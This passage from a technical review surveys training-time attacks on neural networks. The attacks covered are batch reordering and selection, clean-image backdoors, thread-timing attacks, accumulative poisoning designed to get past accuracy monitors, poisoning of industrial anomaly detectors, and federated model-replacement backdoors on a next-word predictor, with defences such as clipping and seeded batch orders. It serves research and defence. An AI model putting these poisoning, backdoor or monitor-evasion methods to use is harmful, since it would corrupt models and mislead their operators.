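The 26–31% for reshuffling comes from the end of the first epoch, before the attack began. In almost every later epoch, the network did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell comparably, from 75.6% to 18–31% with reshuffling and to 51–54% with reordering. On AG News, a dataset of news articles classified by topic, reordering did no clear harm. Reshuffling cut accuracy there from 90.9% to 57–66% under three of the sorting rules, but only to 89% under the fourth.

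In the CIFAR-10 reordering runs, the attacker stored the batches from the first epoch and sent the same ones, in a new order, in every later epoch. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, according to the fuller results from Shumailov and colleagues. But when the training program drew new batches in each epoch and the attacker only reordered those, accuracy fell by only about 0 to 1.6 points.

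Storing the batches has a side effect that may explain most of the difference. Training programs usually crop and rotate each image differently in every epoch to keep the network from memorising the pixels. Shumailov and colleagues note that stored batches keep their old crops and rotations. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Training accuracy was higher under the attack than in clean training (above 99% compared with 95.5%), but test accuracy was lower, which is the usual pattern when a network memorises its training set. Replaying the stored batches in random order would test the explanation. If test accuracy still dropped by about ten points, the order of the batches would explain little of the drop.

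Shumailov and colleagues tested a single attack by reordering the data only in the tenth epoch and using random order in all the others. The most damaging order put images of only one class in each batch, which made the network lose most of what it had learned. With low-to-high reordering, performance was still 3% lower at epoch 100. They describe the damage as lasting for more than 90 epochs, but that is the rest of the run, so it isn't clear whether or when the network would have caught up.

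Their error bars show variation between batches, not between training runs, so we can't use them to judge how much of the 3% could be chance. The 3% is well outside the 1.7-point range of Jordan's 16-epoch runs on clean data, though Jordan used a different network and training recipe.

If the gap is real, the steep direction in the one-parameter model does not explain it, because a shift in that direction soon fades. Even with batches of 128, about 35,000 steps separate the attack from the end of the run. The single bad epoch must then have pushed the network a long way in flat directions or into a different valley.

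After a single attack, the network regains most of the lost accuracy, but if the attacker repeats the reshuffling in every epoch, it never gets a clean epoch in which to recover. The comparison shows little else about the effect of attack frequency, because one schedule attacks 99 times as many epochs as the other and there is no schedule in between, such as an attack every few epochs. The choice of the tenth epoch for the single attack was also arbitrary.

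Reordering the data in a single epoch may be enough for a narrower aim. Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, used this method to control a model's accuracy on particular groups in the data. The effect on overall performance was negligible, so damage of this kind would be hard to see in the overall accuracy. They also found that what a network learns about under-represented groups is especially volatile during training.

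### A backdoor made from clean images

Batch replacement can plant a backdoor even though the model never trains on an image with the trigger. The attacker puts the trigger on some images, gives them the target label and computes the gradient that this poisoned batch would produce. The attacker then draws random sets (300 in the main experiment) of untouched, correctly labelled images and sends the model the set whose gradient is closest to the poisoned one. A training step depends on its batch only through the average gradient, so the parameters change roughly as they would have on the poisoned batch.

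This works only if clean images can produce a gradient close to the required one. For instance, if every available gradient were a multiple of (1, 2), no selection of images could produce (1, 1).

Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16, another image network, using CIFAR-10 and two triggers: a flag-like pattern over the whole image and nine white lines. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, with the standard deviation across target classes.

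| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.2 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Images with the trigger and false labels | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Clean images, flag, attacker sees the model | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Clean images, flag, surrogate only | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Clean images, lines, attacker sees the model | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
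| Clean images, lines, surrogate only | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

The paper's headline figures are 91% ± 13 with access to the model and 68% ± 19 without it, but the first comes from batches of 32 and the second from batches of 128. When the batch size is the same, access adds about 35 points with batches of 32 and only about one point with batches of 128. The choice of trigger matters more than access or batch size, and the white-lines trigger barely works without access. In every case, clean accuracy stayed close to a normally trained network's.

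The number of chosen batches is uncertain. The main text describes up to 20 for every 50,000 ordinary examples over ten epochs, and then another 80. The caption of the results table describes ten normal epochs followed by 10 chosen batches, and an appendix gives the number as 90. The total could therefore be anywhere from 10 to about 280. The poisoning schedule also differs, with light repetition followed by a burst in the main text and only a burst in the caption.

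The discrepancy matters more because a handful of batches may not always be enough. Shumailov and colleagues report that most models converged after 3 to 5 batches, but their results for a simpler task, changing the model's answer on one image, vary by network. In that task, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 needed 3 to 5 chosen batches, MobileNet needed 10, and VGG-16 needed about 50. The backdoor experiment used VGG-16, so 3 to 5 batches may be too few there.

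Selecting clean data gives rather imprecise control over a network. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that reordering real data is unlikely to make training arrive at the exact parameters of another model. A backdoor is an easier goal, because many different sets of parameters would produce the same behaviour.

### Ordering the first hundred examples

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried a much smaller intervention on a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, no gradient flows through it and it may never recover. Researchers call such a unit a dying ReLU.

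Their attacker can see the model and tries to push units into that state by choosing which examples come first. Starting from the initial network, the attacker tries examples one at a time and keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum of weights in a chosen layer. The attacker then repeats the search for the second place, the third and so on. To save time, the search covers only 5,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The chosen images go first, followed by all the others.

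| Examples ordered | Test accuracy after one epoch | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.96% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 95.04% |

Ordering 100 examples lowered accuracy by 0.89 percentage points after five epochs, or 89 of the 10,000 test images. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same random seed. Ordering 50 examples reduced final accuracy less than ordering 20, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are mostly noise. All four attacked runs finished below the clean one, but they share that single clean run as their baseline, so this is weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be. They measured only accuracy, not the number of dead units, so the results do not confirm that dying ReLUs caused the drop in accuracy.

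They got larger effects by adding poisoned images. They put a local copy of the network into a harmful state, either by ordering its data or by rearranging its weights, and computed the gradient for one digit in that state. They then used gradient inversion, which reconstructs an input from its gradient, to make synthetic images with a similar gradient. Separate networks each trained on the usual 60,000 images plus 200 synthetic ones (a poisoning rate of 0.33%), all labeled with the same digit, in shuffled order. After five epochs, or 1,000 poisoned exposures, most of these networks had an accuracy of 86–88%, compared with about 96% for clean training.

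More poison did not do more harm. With 200 synthetic images for each of the ten digits, accuracy started low but was close to normal by the third epoch in one version of the attack and by the fourth in the other. The pushes for different digits may partly cancel out, as Rolnick and colleagues argued for random labels. The typical loss of nine or ten points is about what a network would lose if it stopped recognising one digit, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set. It would regain that accuracy suddenly on relearning the digit. Two of the single-digit runs did recover abruptly, but Li and colleagues give only the overall accuracy, so this explanation is a guess.

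### Why the effects differ so much

Reordering the data removed almost all the accuracy in one study and less than one point in the other. The most obvious difference between the studies is how much of the order they changed. Shumailov and colleagues sorted all the data in 99 of 100 epochs. Li and colleagues chose the images for 100 of the 300,000 positions in five epochs, or for 500 if the same images also came first in the later epochs. Their description doesn't specify which. The first 100 came at the start of training, when the network had learned nothing that the attack could destroy, and nearly a full epoch of other examples followed. In the steep directions of the one-parameter model, almost none of such an early push would remain.

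The learning rate probably contributed as well. For CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.1. The usual default is 0.001. The expansion does not apply exactly to Adam, but large steps should make order matter more. They also found that their attacks needed a sufficiently high learning rate. The same attack may therefore have less effect on a carefully tuned training run.

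The type of network may also matter. ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalisation, which rescales each example's signals by averages over its whole batch. A batch of very similar images distorts those averages, so reshuffling could do damage unrelated to the η² term. The MNIST network was a plain stack of fully connected layers.

The 0.89-point drop on MNIST is probably best compared with reordering freshly drawn batches, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0 to 1.6 points. Mild changes to the order seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, and the collapse requires an attacker who chooses the contents of each batch.

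### Timing the updates of parallel threads

In asynchronous training, many threads run in parallel, and each one reads the shared parameters, computes a gradient and writes its update without waiting for the others. An attacker can change only when an update arrives and leave the data and the batches alone. In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) considered a customer who trains inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the operating system cannot read or modify. The operating system still decides when each thread runs, so an attacker who controls it can pause a thread.

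In the simplest attack, the attacker pauses a thread early in training, when the learning rate is 0.1, and releases it at the end, when the other threads use 0.001. Its update is then about 100 times as large as it should be. A few such updates ruined a ResNet-18 that had reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The attacker can also wait for a thread that happens to draw many images of one class. With batches of 64, about one or two batches in 200 epochs have at least 30% of their images from a given class. Two late updates from such batches raised the share of images that the model assigned to that class from about 10% to between 26% and 37%. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied these updates directly to a trained model. They checked separately, on a machine with an enclave, that an attacker could control the threads this way.

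For the attack to work, the attacker has to release the thread just before training stops, because the loss jumps after a late update but falls again if normal training continues. Making all threads wait for each other after every epoch would prevent a thread from using an outdated learning rate. It would not stop another version of the attack, in which many threads compute their updates from the same parameters and then write them one after another.

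### Verifiable randomness

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from, as cryptographers do for their keys. Few developers could do this at present. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined the random number generators in widely used machine learning software and found no framework that runs a full battery of statistical tests on its generators. Keras, a popular library, sets its default seed to a fixed piece of text. A seed determines the entire sequence of random numbers, so anyone who knows it can work out the order of the batches. An attacker who knows the order could also time ordinary data poisoning by altering only the examples the model will see at a chosen moment.

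One remedy is to compute the seed from the data. In a scheme from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), changing one bit of one example produces a completely different, random-looking order, so whoever trains the model cannot choose an order that suits them. In a similar method from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset sets the order, and an outsider can check the order without seeing the data. The method does not prevent poisoning of the data itself.

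A dishonest trainer could still make tiny changes to the data, get a new order each time and keep the most harmful one. This would do little to overall accuracy. The narrow range of accuracy across Jordan's 60,000 runs suggests that an attacker would gain little from trying that many random orders, and no realistic number of attempts would produce an order sorted by loss. The attack might do more harm to accuracy on small groups, which varies more with the order.

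These schemes protect an outside party from a dishonest trainer. In Shumailov and colleagues' attack, the developer is honest, and something in the storage system swaps the examples on the way to the model. Besides using a sound seed, the training program must also check that each batch contains the examples the seed prescribes, for instance by comparing their fingerprints with a list made before training. Statistical tests on the order alone could easily miss the attack, because a sequence sorted by loss can look random to anyone who knows only the examples' positions in the dataset.

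## Slow poisoning of models that learn from a live data stream

The training runs described so far use a fixed dataset and then end. In online learning, a deployed model keeps updating as new data arrive, such as clicks on recommendations, users' photographs or sensor readings. An attacker who supplies some of this data can adapt each batch to the current state of the model. The operator can also monitor the model, typically by tracking its accuracy and halting updates if it drops. An attacker who lowers accuracy a little with every batch may therefore trigger a halt before doing much harm.

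### Where in a stream poison does most harm

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies which examples in a stream an attacker should alter. A semi-online attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream, for instance because a company will deploy that version. A fully online attacker wants to do the most total harm across every version of the model produced during the stream.

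They trained linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, on streams of 400 examples. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter only a fixed number of examples. Fixing that number avoids the main problem with the iris experiment, where poisoning more often also meant using more poison. The table shows where two search methods placed most of the alterations, depending on how the learning rate changed with the step number t.

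| Learning rate | Semi-online attacker | Fully online attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, sometimes spread out |
| Falls as 1/√t | End | Start, sometimes spread out |
| Falls as 1/t | Start | Start |

The one-parameter model leads to much the same conclusion. With a constant learning rate and ηλ = 0.01, a push from the first of 400 examples shrinks to about 2% of its original size by the end, so a semi-online attacker should wait. A fully online attacker gains from acting early because an early push affects more versions of the model.

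If the learning rate is c/t, late pushes are small and clean data correct early ones more and more slowly. Of a push at step i, roughly this much remains at step T:

(c/i) × (i/T)^(cλ)

This decreases with i whenever cλ is below 1, so the earliest examples have the largest effect on the final model. With cλ = 0.5, the first of 400 examples has about 20 times as much influence as the last.

Wang and Chaudhuri also tested a mixed schedule, which concentrates part of the poison at the start and spaces the rest evenly. It was the most effective attack overall in the fully online setting. The best share to concentrate at the start ranged from none to 75% of the poison, depending on the learning rate and the dataset. They suggested that averaging recent versions of the classifier would make it less dependent on a few examples, but they did not test this.

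### Preparing a model for one harmful batch

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to get past a monitor that tracks accuracy. In a long accumulative phase, the attacker makes small changes to the incoming images. These keep accuracy within its normal range but make the model more sensitive to one particular later batch, called the "trigger batch". A single update on that batch then causes most of the drop in accuracy. Unlike the trigger in a backdoor, the trigger batch takes effect during training, so the attacker needs no control over the images that the model later classifies.

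Write g_val for the gradient of the loss on a set of clean validation images, and g_final for the gradient of the final batch. For a small learning rate η, the validation loss after the final step is approximately:

loss before the step − η × (g_val · g_final)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the step then lowers the validation loss. Suppose g_val is (1, 2) and g_final is (3, 1). Their product is 5, so with η = 0.1 the loss falls by about 0.5. If the attacker changes g_final to (3, −4), the product is −5 and the step raises the loss by about 0.5.

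The attacker's objective is to make g_val · g_final as low as possible, on the condition that the validation loss before the final step rises by no more than a tolerance γ. An ordinary poisoning attack changes only the final batch. Pang and colleagues also change the parameters at which the model meets it, by altering the pixels of each earlier batch so as to maximise:

g_altered · (g_clean + w × s)

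Here g_altered is the gradient of the altered batch, and g_clean is the batch's gradient before alteration. The vector s is the gradient of g_val · g_final with respect to the parameters, and w is its weight. Agreement with g_clean keeps the model accurate, while agreement with s makes the final batch more harmful, because gradient descent moves the parameters against s and so lowers g_val · g_final.

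The two aims can be compatible because s depends on the curvature of the loss. Training can move the model's parameters to a point where the loss is about the same but changes more steeply nearby.

The final batch can even be clean. Averaged over many clean batches, however, g_final is the full gradient, and its product with a very similar g_val can hardly be negative. The attack must therefore exploit peculiarities of the chosen batch or cause a step so large that the approximation fails. To exploit the batch's peculiarities, the attacker has to know the batch in advance, and the published algorithm does use it at every earlier step, along with the model's current parameters.

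### Accuracy before and after the final batch

Pang and colleagues simulated a data stream with CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 40 epochs and then started the attack. They stopped the accumulative phase early if accuracy fell below about 80%. The attacker could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most a set amount.

| Final batch | Accumulative phase | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
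|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 83.38% | 84.07% | +0.69 |
| Clean | Yes | 80.90% | 76.94% | −3.95 |
| Altered by up to 0.1 | No | 83.38% | 80.52% | −2.86 |
| Altered by up to 0.1 | Yes | 81.20% | 74.29% | −6.91 |
| Same, re-optimised during the phase | Yes | 81.16% | 70.13% | −11.04 |

The accumulative phase more than doubled the damage from an altered final batch, and the damage nearly quadrupled when that batch was re-optimised as the model changed. Another version increased the drop to 11.99 points, but it also raised the optimiser's momentum setting from 0.9 to 1.1 during the accumulative phase, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do.

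The attack still works when the attacker alters only some of the images. With re-optimisation, the final step caused a 12.03-point drop when the attacker altered every image in each batch and a 6.23-point drop when they altered 10%.

The accumulative phase itself lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. This drop may well pass as normal variation, since 100 clean batches lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 84.4% in a later simulation of the same kind, described below. Pang and colleagues measured the damage immediately after the final step, so it is unclear how quickly clean data would repair it. An operator with a saved copy of the model could also restore it.

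The paper's best-known result is a fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step. It comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices send updates to a shared model. The attacker altered the updates directly, which requires much stronger access than changing images. The accumulative phase lasted 1,000 steps, or two epochs after 40 clean ones, so even with every update in that phase altered, less than 5% of the training was poisoned.

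In the same simulation, accuracy fell further when the accumulative phase was longer. With a clean final batch, accuracy after the last step was 84.12% following 50 accumulative steps, 63.02% following 200 and 41.71% following 500. With a poisoned final batch, the figures were 68.68%, 34.36% and 15.59%. A longer phase also means more poison, so these runs do not show whether spreading the same amount over more steps would help the attacker.

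### Gradient clipping and anomaly detection

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a set bound, which limits how far one batch can move the model. Pang and colleagues tested it in the federated simulation. The table gives accuracy after the final step. In the middle column, the attacker multiplied the loss on the poisoned batch by 20 to make its gradient larger.

| Bound on gradient length | Poisoned final batch alone | Accumulative phase, then a clean final batch |
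|---|---|---|
| None | 41.12% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

A clipping bound of 1 completely stops the single poisoned batch but not the accumulative attack, which can build up damage over many small gradients. A bound of 0.1 prevents nearly all of the damage from both, but tight clipping also slows ordinary learning.

They also tried four anomaly detectors, which score how unusual an image looks to the network compared with clean training images. Images from the accumulative phase looked less unusual than those from an ordinary poisoning attack. They reported average scores at different sizes of pixel change rather than detection rates, so we can't tell how many poisoned images a detector would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

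### Comparing the model with an older copy

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence that uses an earlier version of the model. The attacker designs each poisoned image for the current parameters, so an older version may respond to it quite differently. Their measure, Memorization Discrepancy, is the difference between the class probabilities that the two versions produce for the same image. They mostly compute it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the probabilities are identical.

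The age of the older version matters a great deal. The table gives mean discrepancies on CIFAR-10 for two types of network.

| Epochs between versions | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

Poisoned images stand out at every interval shown for ResNet, but only at the longer intervals for VGG-11. At 4 and 20 epochs, the poisoned images for VGG-11 score slightly lower than clean ones. An operator would therefore need to keep a fairly old copy of the model, preferably from before any untrusted data arrived, and check which interval works for their network.

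The defence, Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction, alters suspicious images instead of discarding them. If an image's discrepancy is above a threshold, the training program changes its pixels in small steps that lower the model's loss on it, roughly the reverse of what an attacker would do. The program stops once the discrepancy falls below the threshold or it reaches the step limit. The threshold rises with each batch because the discrepancy of clean images also grows as the model moves away from the old copy.

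Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on a ResNet-18 that started at 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared it with clipping and with a form of adversarial training that corrects all images, clean or not.

| Defence | Clean stream | Poisoned, before final batch | Poisoned, after final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
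| Sample correction | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

Sample correction preserved 26.9 points of accuracy that the undefended model lost, or about four fifths of the gap between the poisoned and clean streams. Clipping preserved slightly less, 24.7 points, but did better on the clean stream. On two other image datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-100, sample correction beat adversarial training by 0.1 and 1.0 points, both within the variation between runs. The measure is useful for finding poison, but the evidence for using this correction instead of simple clipping is rather weak.

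The attack in this test was also fairly quick. The attacker sent the final batch once the training loss had reached a monitored limit, which took one poisoned batch without a defence and three with any of the defences. By then, the undefended model's accuracy had fallen by more than ten points, so monitoring accuracy might have revealed the attack. The test is weaker evidence about attacks that spread smaller changes over hundreds of batches.

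An attacker who knows about the defence can try to keep the discrepancy low. Zhu and colleagues added this constraint to the attack and ran it on an undefended model. As they tightened the constraint, the drop from the final batch shrank from 30 points to about 5, so keeping the discrepancy low removed most of the damage.

### Gradual poisoning of industrial detectors

An anomaly detector in a factory or water plant learns how sensor readings normally behave and raises an alarm when they deviate. Operators retrain it periodically on recent data because pumps wear out and conditions change. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested whether an attacker who controls a sensor could use this retraining to make a later attack look normal.

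The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm. Only readings that raise no alarm enter the next training set, so the attacker has to change the signal gradually. In the simpler of two methods, the attacker tries a false signal halfway between the last accepted one and the final target, and takes a smaller step if that would raise an alarm. After the detector retrains on the accepted signal, the attacker tries to move closer to the target.

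The experiments used recordings from a small-scale water treatment plant in Singapore and ten attacks that falsify sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows. None of the ten could get past the detector at full size. Four succeeded at reduced size, one of them without poison because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Halving the threshold blocked that attack, and adding two related sensors to the detector blocked the other three.

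Kravchik and Shabtai attribute the resistance mainly to the physical links between readings. The water level in a tank depends on the flow into it, so a false level conflicts with the true flow. Training the detector to accept that conflict tends to worsen its predictions on clean data and cause false alarms. They also suggest that the network had too few parameters to learn the false pattern separately. The ResNet-18 in the image experiments plausibly differs in this respect, since it has millions of parameters and probably many more directions in which it can change without losing accuracy.

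The detector retrained on a mixture of old and new readings, and the old readings also slowed the attacker down. In tests with artificial signals, the number of poisoned samples needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data. For the largest successful attack on one type of signal, the attacker needed more poisoned samples than there were training samples.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) largely reversed the result in a follow-up with a changed test, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. When the detector processed sequences of two readings, all seven of the water-plant attacks they tried succeeded, using between 1 and 11 poisoned samples. With sequences of 30 readings, six of the seven still worked but needed between 5 and 39 samples.

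The two papers differ in several ways, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal. The follow-up simulated the recorded attacks by applying similar changes to normal data, because the recordings do not include the true readings during an attack. Some of these changes were probably milder than the recorded ones. In one recorded attack, a water-level reading reached 1.81 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1, whereas the follow-up shifted the same sensor by 1.0. The first paper's claim that physical data resist poisoning now looks too strong, although the attacker still needed control of a sensor and detailed knowledge of the detector.

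The number of samples also sets a minimum duration for the attack. The simulated detector retrained after every poisoned sample, so 39 samples meant about 39 rounds of retraining. If a plant retrained weekly, that would take nine months. In tests with artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any target. They also note that natural changes in the plant could undo the poisoning and that an operator might notice a long attack.

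Using two detectors at once can lengthen the attack further. For one artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 samples to fool a detector that used short sequences, 5 to fool one that used long sequences, and 62 to fool both together.

An attacker who does not know when the detector retrains can estimate the longest likely time between retrainings and wait longer than that between poisoning rounds. Otherwise the next false signal may arrive before the detector has learned to accept the last one. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied another difficulty for the attacker in a simulated chemical plant. The plant's controls react to the false readings, which can make the poison easier to detect.

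*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) calls a defence weak if a simple attack succeeds after altering few examples, and strong if no attack succeeds however many examples it alters. By that standard, long sequences and paired detectors are not strong defences, but they can make an attack impractically slow.

### Models that learn one task after another

In continual learning, a model is meant to learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes such models as more resistant to traditional poisoning. In 2025, it still listed gradual poisoning over many learning cycles as a subject for future research.

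An attacker may need to poison only one task. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who cannot see the model and a model that keeps no examples from earlier tasks. It points out that most standard defences do not suit this setting because they assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned. If one of ten equally large tasks is fully poisoned, for example, the poisoning rate is 10% over the whole stream but 100% while the model learns that task. A filter that looks for unusual examples within the current task would have no clean majority to compare them with.

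*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes frequent attacks from infrequent ones, in which the number of poisoned tasks, K, stays fixed however many tasks the model learns. If every task had equal weight in the final model, five poisoned tasks would have 5% of the influence after 100 tasks and 0.5% after 1,000, while an attacker who poisoned every twentieth task would keep a 5% share. The theory also limits the average squared size of the changes in each attack to a budget M, which the attacker can use for a consistent shift in the data or for random variation. This limit applies to each attack separately, so an attacker who poisons more tasks has a larger total budget, K × M, and can deliver more poison, as in the iris experiment.

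## Federated learning: attacking in one round, at intervals or in every round

In federated learning, many phones or organisations train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a sample of participants, and each trains it on its own data, usually for an epoch or more. Each participant then returns an update, which is the difference between its trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

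An attacker who controls some of the participants can act only when the server picks one of them, so the poisoning schedule is partly random. The attacker influences the schedule mainly by controlling more participants. In some newer systems that do not wait for slow participants, the attacker has more control over timing. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks such a system partly by adjusting how often the malicious participants contribute.

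When the server picks a malicious participant, the attacker can poison that participant's data or alter the update it sends. Altering the update, known as model poisoning, can put a backdoor into the shared model in a single round.

### Dilution and scaling

Suppose the server averages 100 updates per round, and a backdoor requires the shared model to move a distance of 1 in a direction in which the other participants' updates don't move it. The attacker trains a local copy with the backdoor and submits an update of length 1. Averaging divides it by 100, so the shared model moves only 0.01 in that direction. If the attacker multiplies the update by 100 first, the shared model moves the whole distance in one round. But if honest updates also have a length of about 1, the attacker's is 100 times as long as anyone else's, and a server that compares the lengths, or norms, of the updates would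 detect it.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this scaling attack model replacement. It works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out, so the averaged model is close to the attacker's.

A server that uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects participants' privacy, sees only the combined update and cannot measure the length of each participant's update. It can still limit the lengths if participants prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, but in 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

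### One scaled update or hundreds of ordinary ones

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. The attacker tried to make an image classifier label cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds, and to make a next-word predictor complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose. In both tasks, the server's averaging rule gave each update a weight of about a hundredth, so the attacker scaled updates by 100.

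In the single-shot test, one malicious participant attacked in one round, and 95 clean rounds followed. The backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task stayed the same. Even a rather weak word-prediction backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds. Poisoned data without scaling failed when used in only one round.

They also varied the share of participants the attacker controlled and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. The last two rows of the table follow from the sampling rates.

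| | Images (CIFAR-10) | Word prediction (Reddit posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 83,293 |
| Sampled per round | 10 | 100 |
| Malicious share, scaled updates | 1% | 0.01% |
| Malicious share for similar success, poisoned data only | 20% | 2.5% |
| Expected malicious updates in 100 rounds, scaled | 10 | about 1 |
| Expected malicious updates in 100 rounds, poisoned data only | 200 | about 250 |

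For word prediction, both attacks in the table reached a mean success rate of about 50%. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 400 participants for data poisoning, which would mean about 50 malicious updates. The "repeated" scaled attack on this task injects only about once per 100 rounds, so its success must come mostly from persistence.

The later defence paper *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic in practical systems than a series of backdoored updates. One reason to agree is that a server can apply a simple limit to the length of updates.

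### Clipping the updates

A server can clip updates just as a training program clips gradients. With a bound M on the length:

clipped update = update / max(1, length / M)

In the example with 100 participants, a bound of 2 would leave most honest updates unchanged, but one attacker could move the shared model by at most 0.02 per round. The attacker would need to attack in at least 50 rounds to move the model the full distance.

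As in the one-parameter model, clean training also undoes some of the shift each round. If it removes 2%, an attacker who acts in every round approaches a shift of 1, while one who acts in every tenth round never gets beyond about 0.11. Clipping hurts the infrequent attacker most, because without it a single scaled update would reach 1 immediately and still have half its effect after 34 rounds.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested several bounds on the length of updates, using a classifier of handwritten digits. Each round used 30 of the 3,383 participants. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on the main task. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding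 a little random noise to the clipped updates helped.

Sun and colleagues also compared random attacks with regular ones. If 0.33% of participants are malicious and the server samples at random, it picks a malicious one about once in ten rounds, though about one in twenty gaps between attacked rounds is longer than 30 rounds. The regular schedule had an attack in exactly every tenth round. They repeated the comparison with 3.3% malicious participants, which gives one attacker per round on average. The regular schedule was only slightly more effective. Both schedules deliver the same number of malicious updates on average, so irregular spacing by itself seems to matter little.

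The difference between the two shares was much larger, and attacks became less successful as the malicious share fell below 1%. But attacking every tenth round also delivers a tenth as many malicious updates as attacking every round, so frequency and total dose changed together, as they did in the iris experiment.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues were less optimistic about clipping. They combined it with noise in rounds of 1,000 participants, and the attack still worked when at least 5% of them were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also badly reduced the word predictor's accuracy. Their attacker divided the change among 50 participants in one round instead of spreading it over many rounds, but averaging produces much the same result either way. In another test, with 100 participants per round, five malicious ones achieved 50% backdoor accuracy with updates that looked normal.

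Later attacks were designed to get past clipping. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) used unusual inputs that few honest participants have in their data, so honest training rarely corrects the backdoor. Its strongest attacks, which occurred once every ten rounds and limited the length of their updates, got past all five defences tested, including clipping. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes an attacker who anticipates the other participants' future updates and succeeds under a tight clipping limit with few chances to act. That attack targets clipping specifically, and other defences, such as taking the median of the updates instead of the average, can reduce its effect.

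### How long the backdoor lasts

Clipping makes it harder to attack in one round, so the attacker has to decide how to use the limited number of rounds in which it takes part. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measures a backdoor's lifespan, defined as the number of rounds for which its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker has left.

The main task was word prediction with 8,000 devices. Ten devices took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one of them in every attacked round. The server always clipped updates to the tightest bound that did not harm normal training. An ordinary attack still reached 100% success on all three sets of trigger sentences, but this took 40 attacked rounds.

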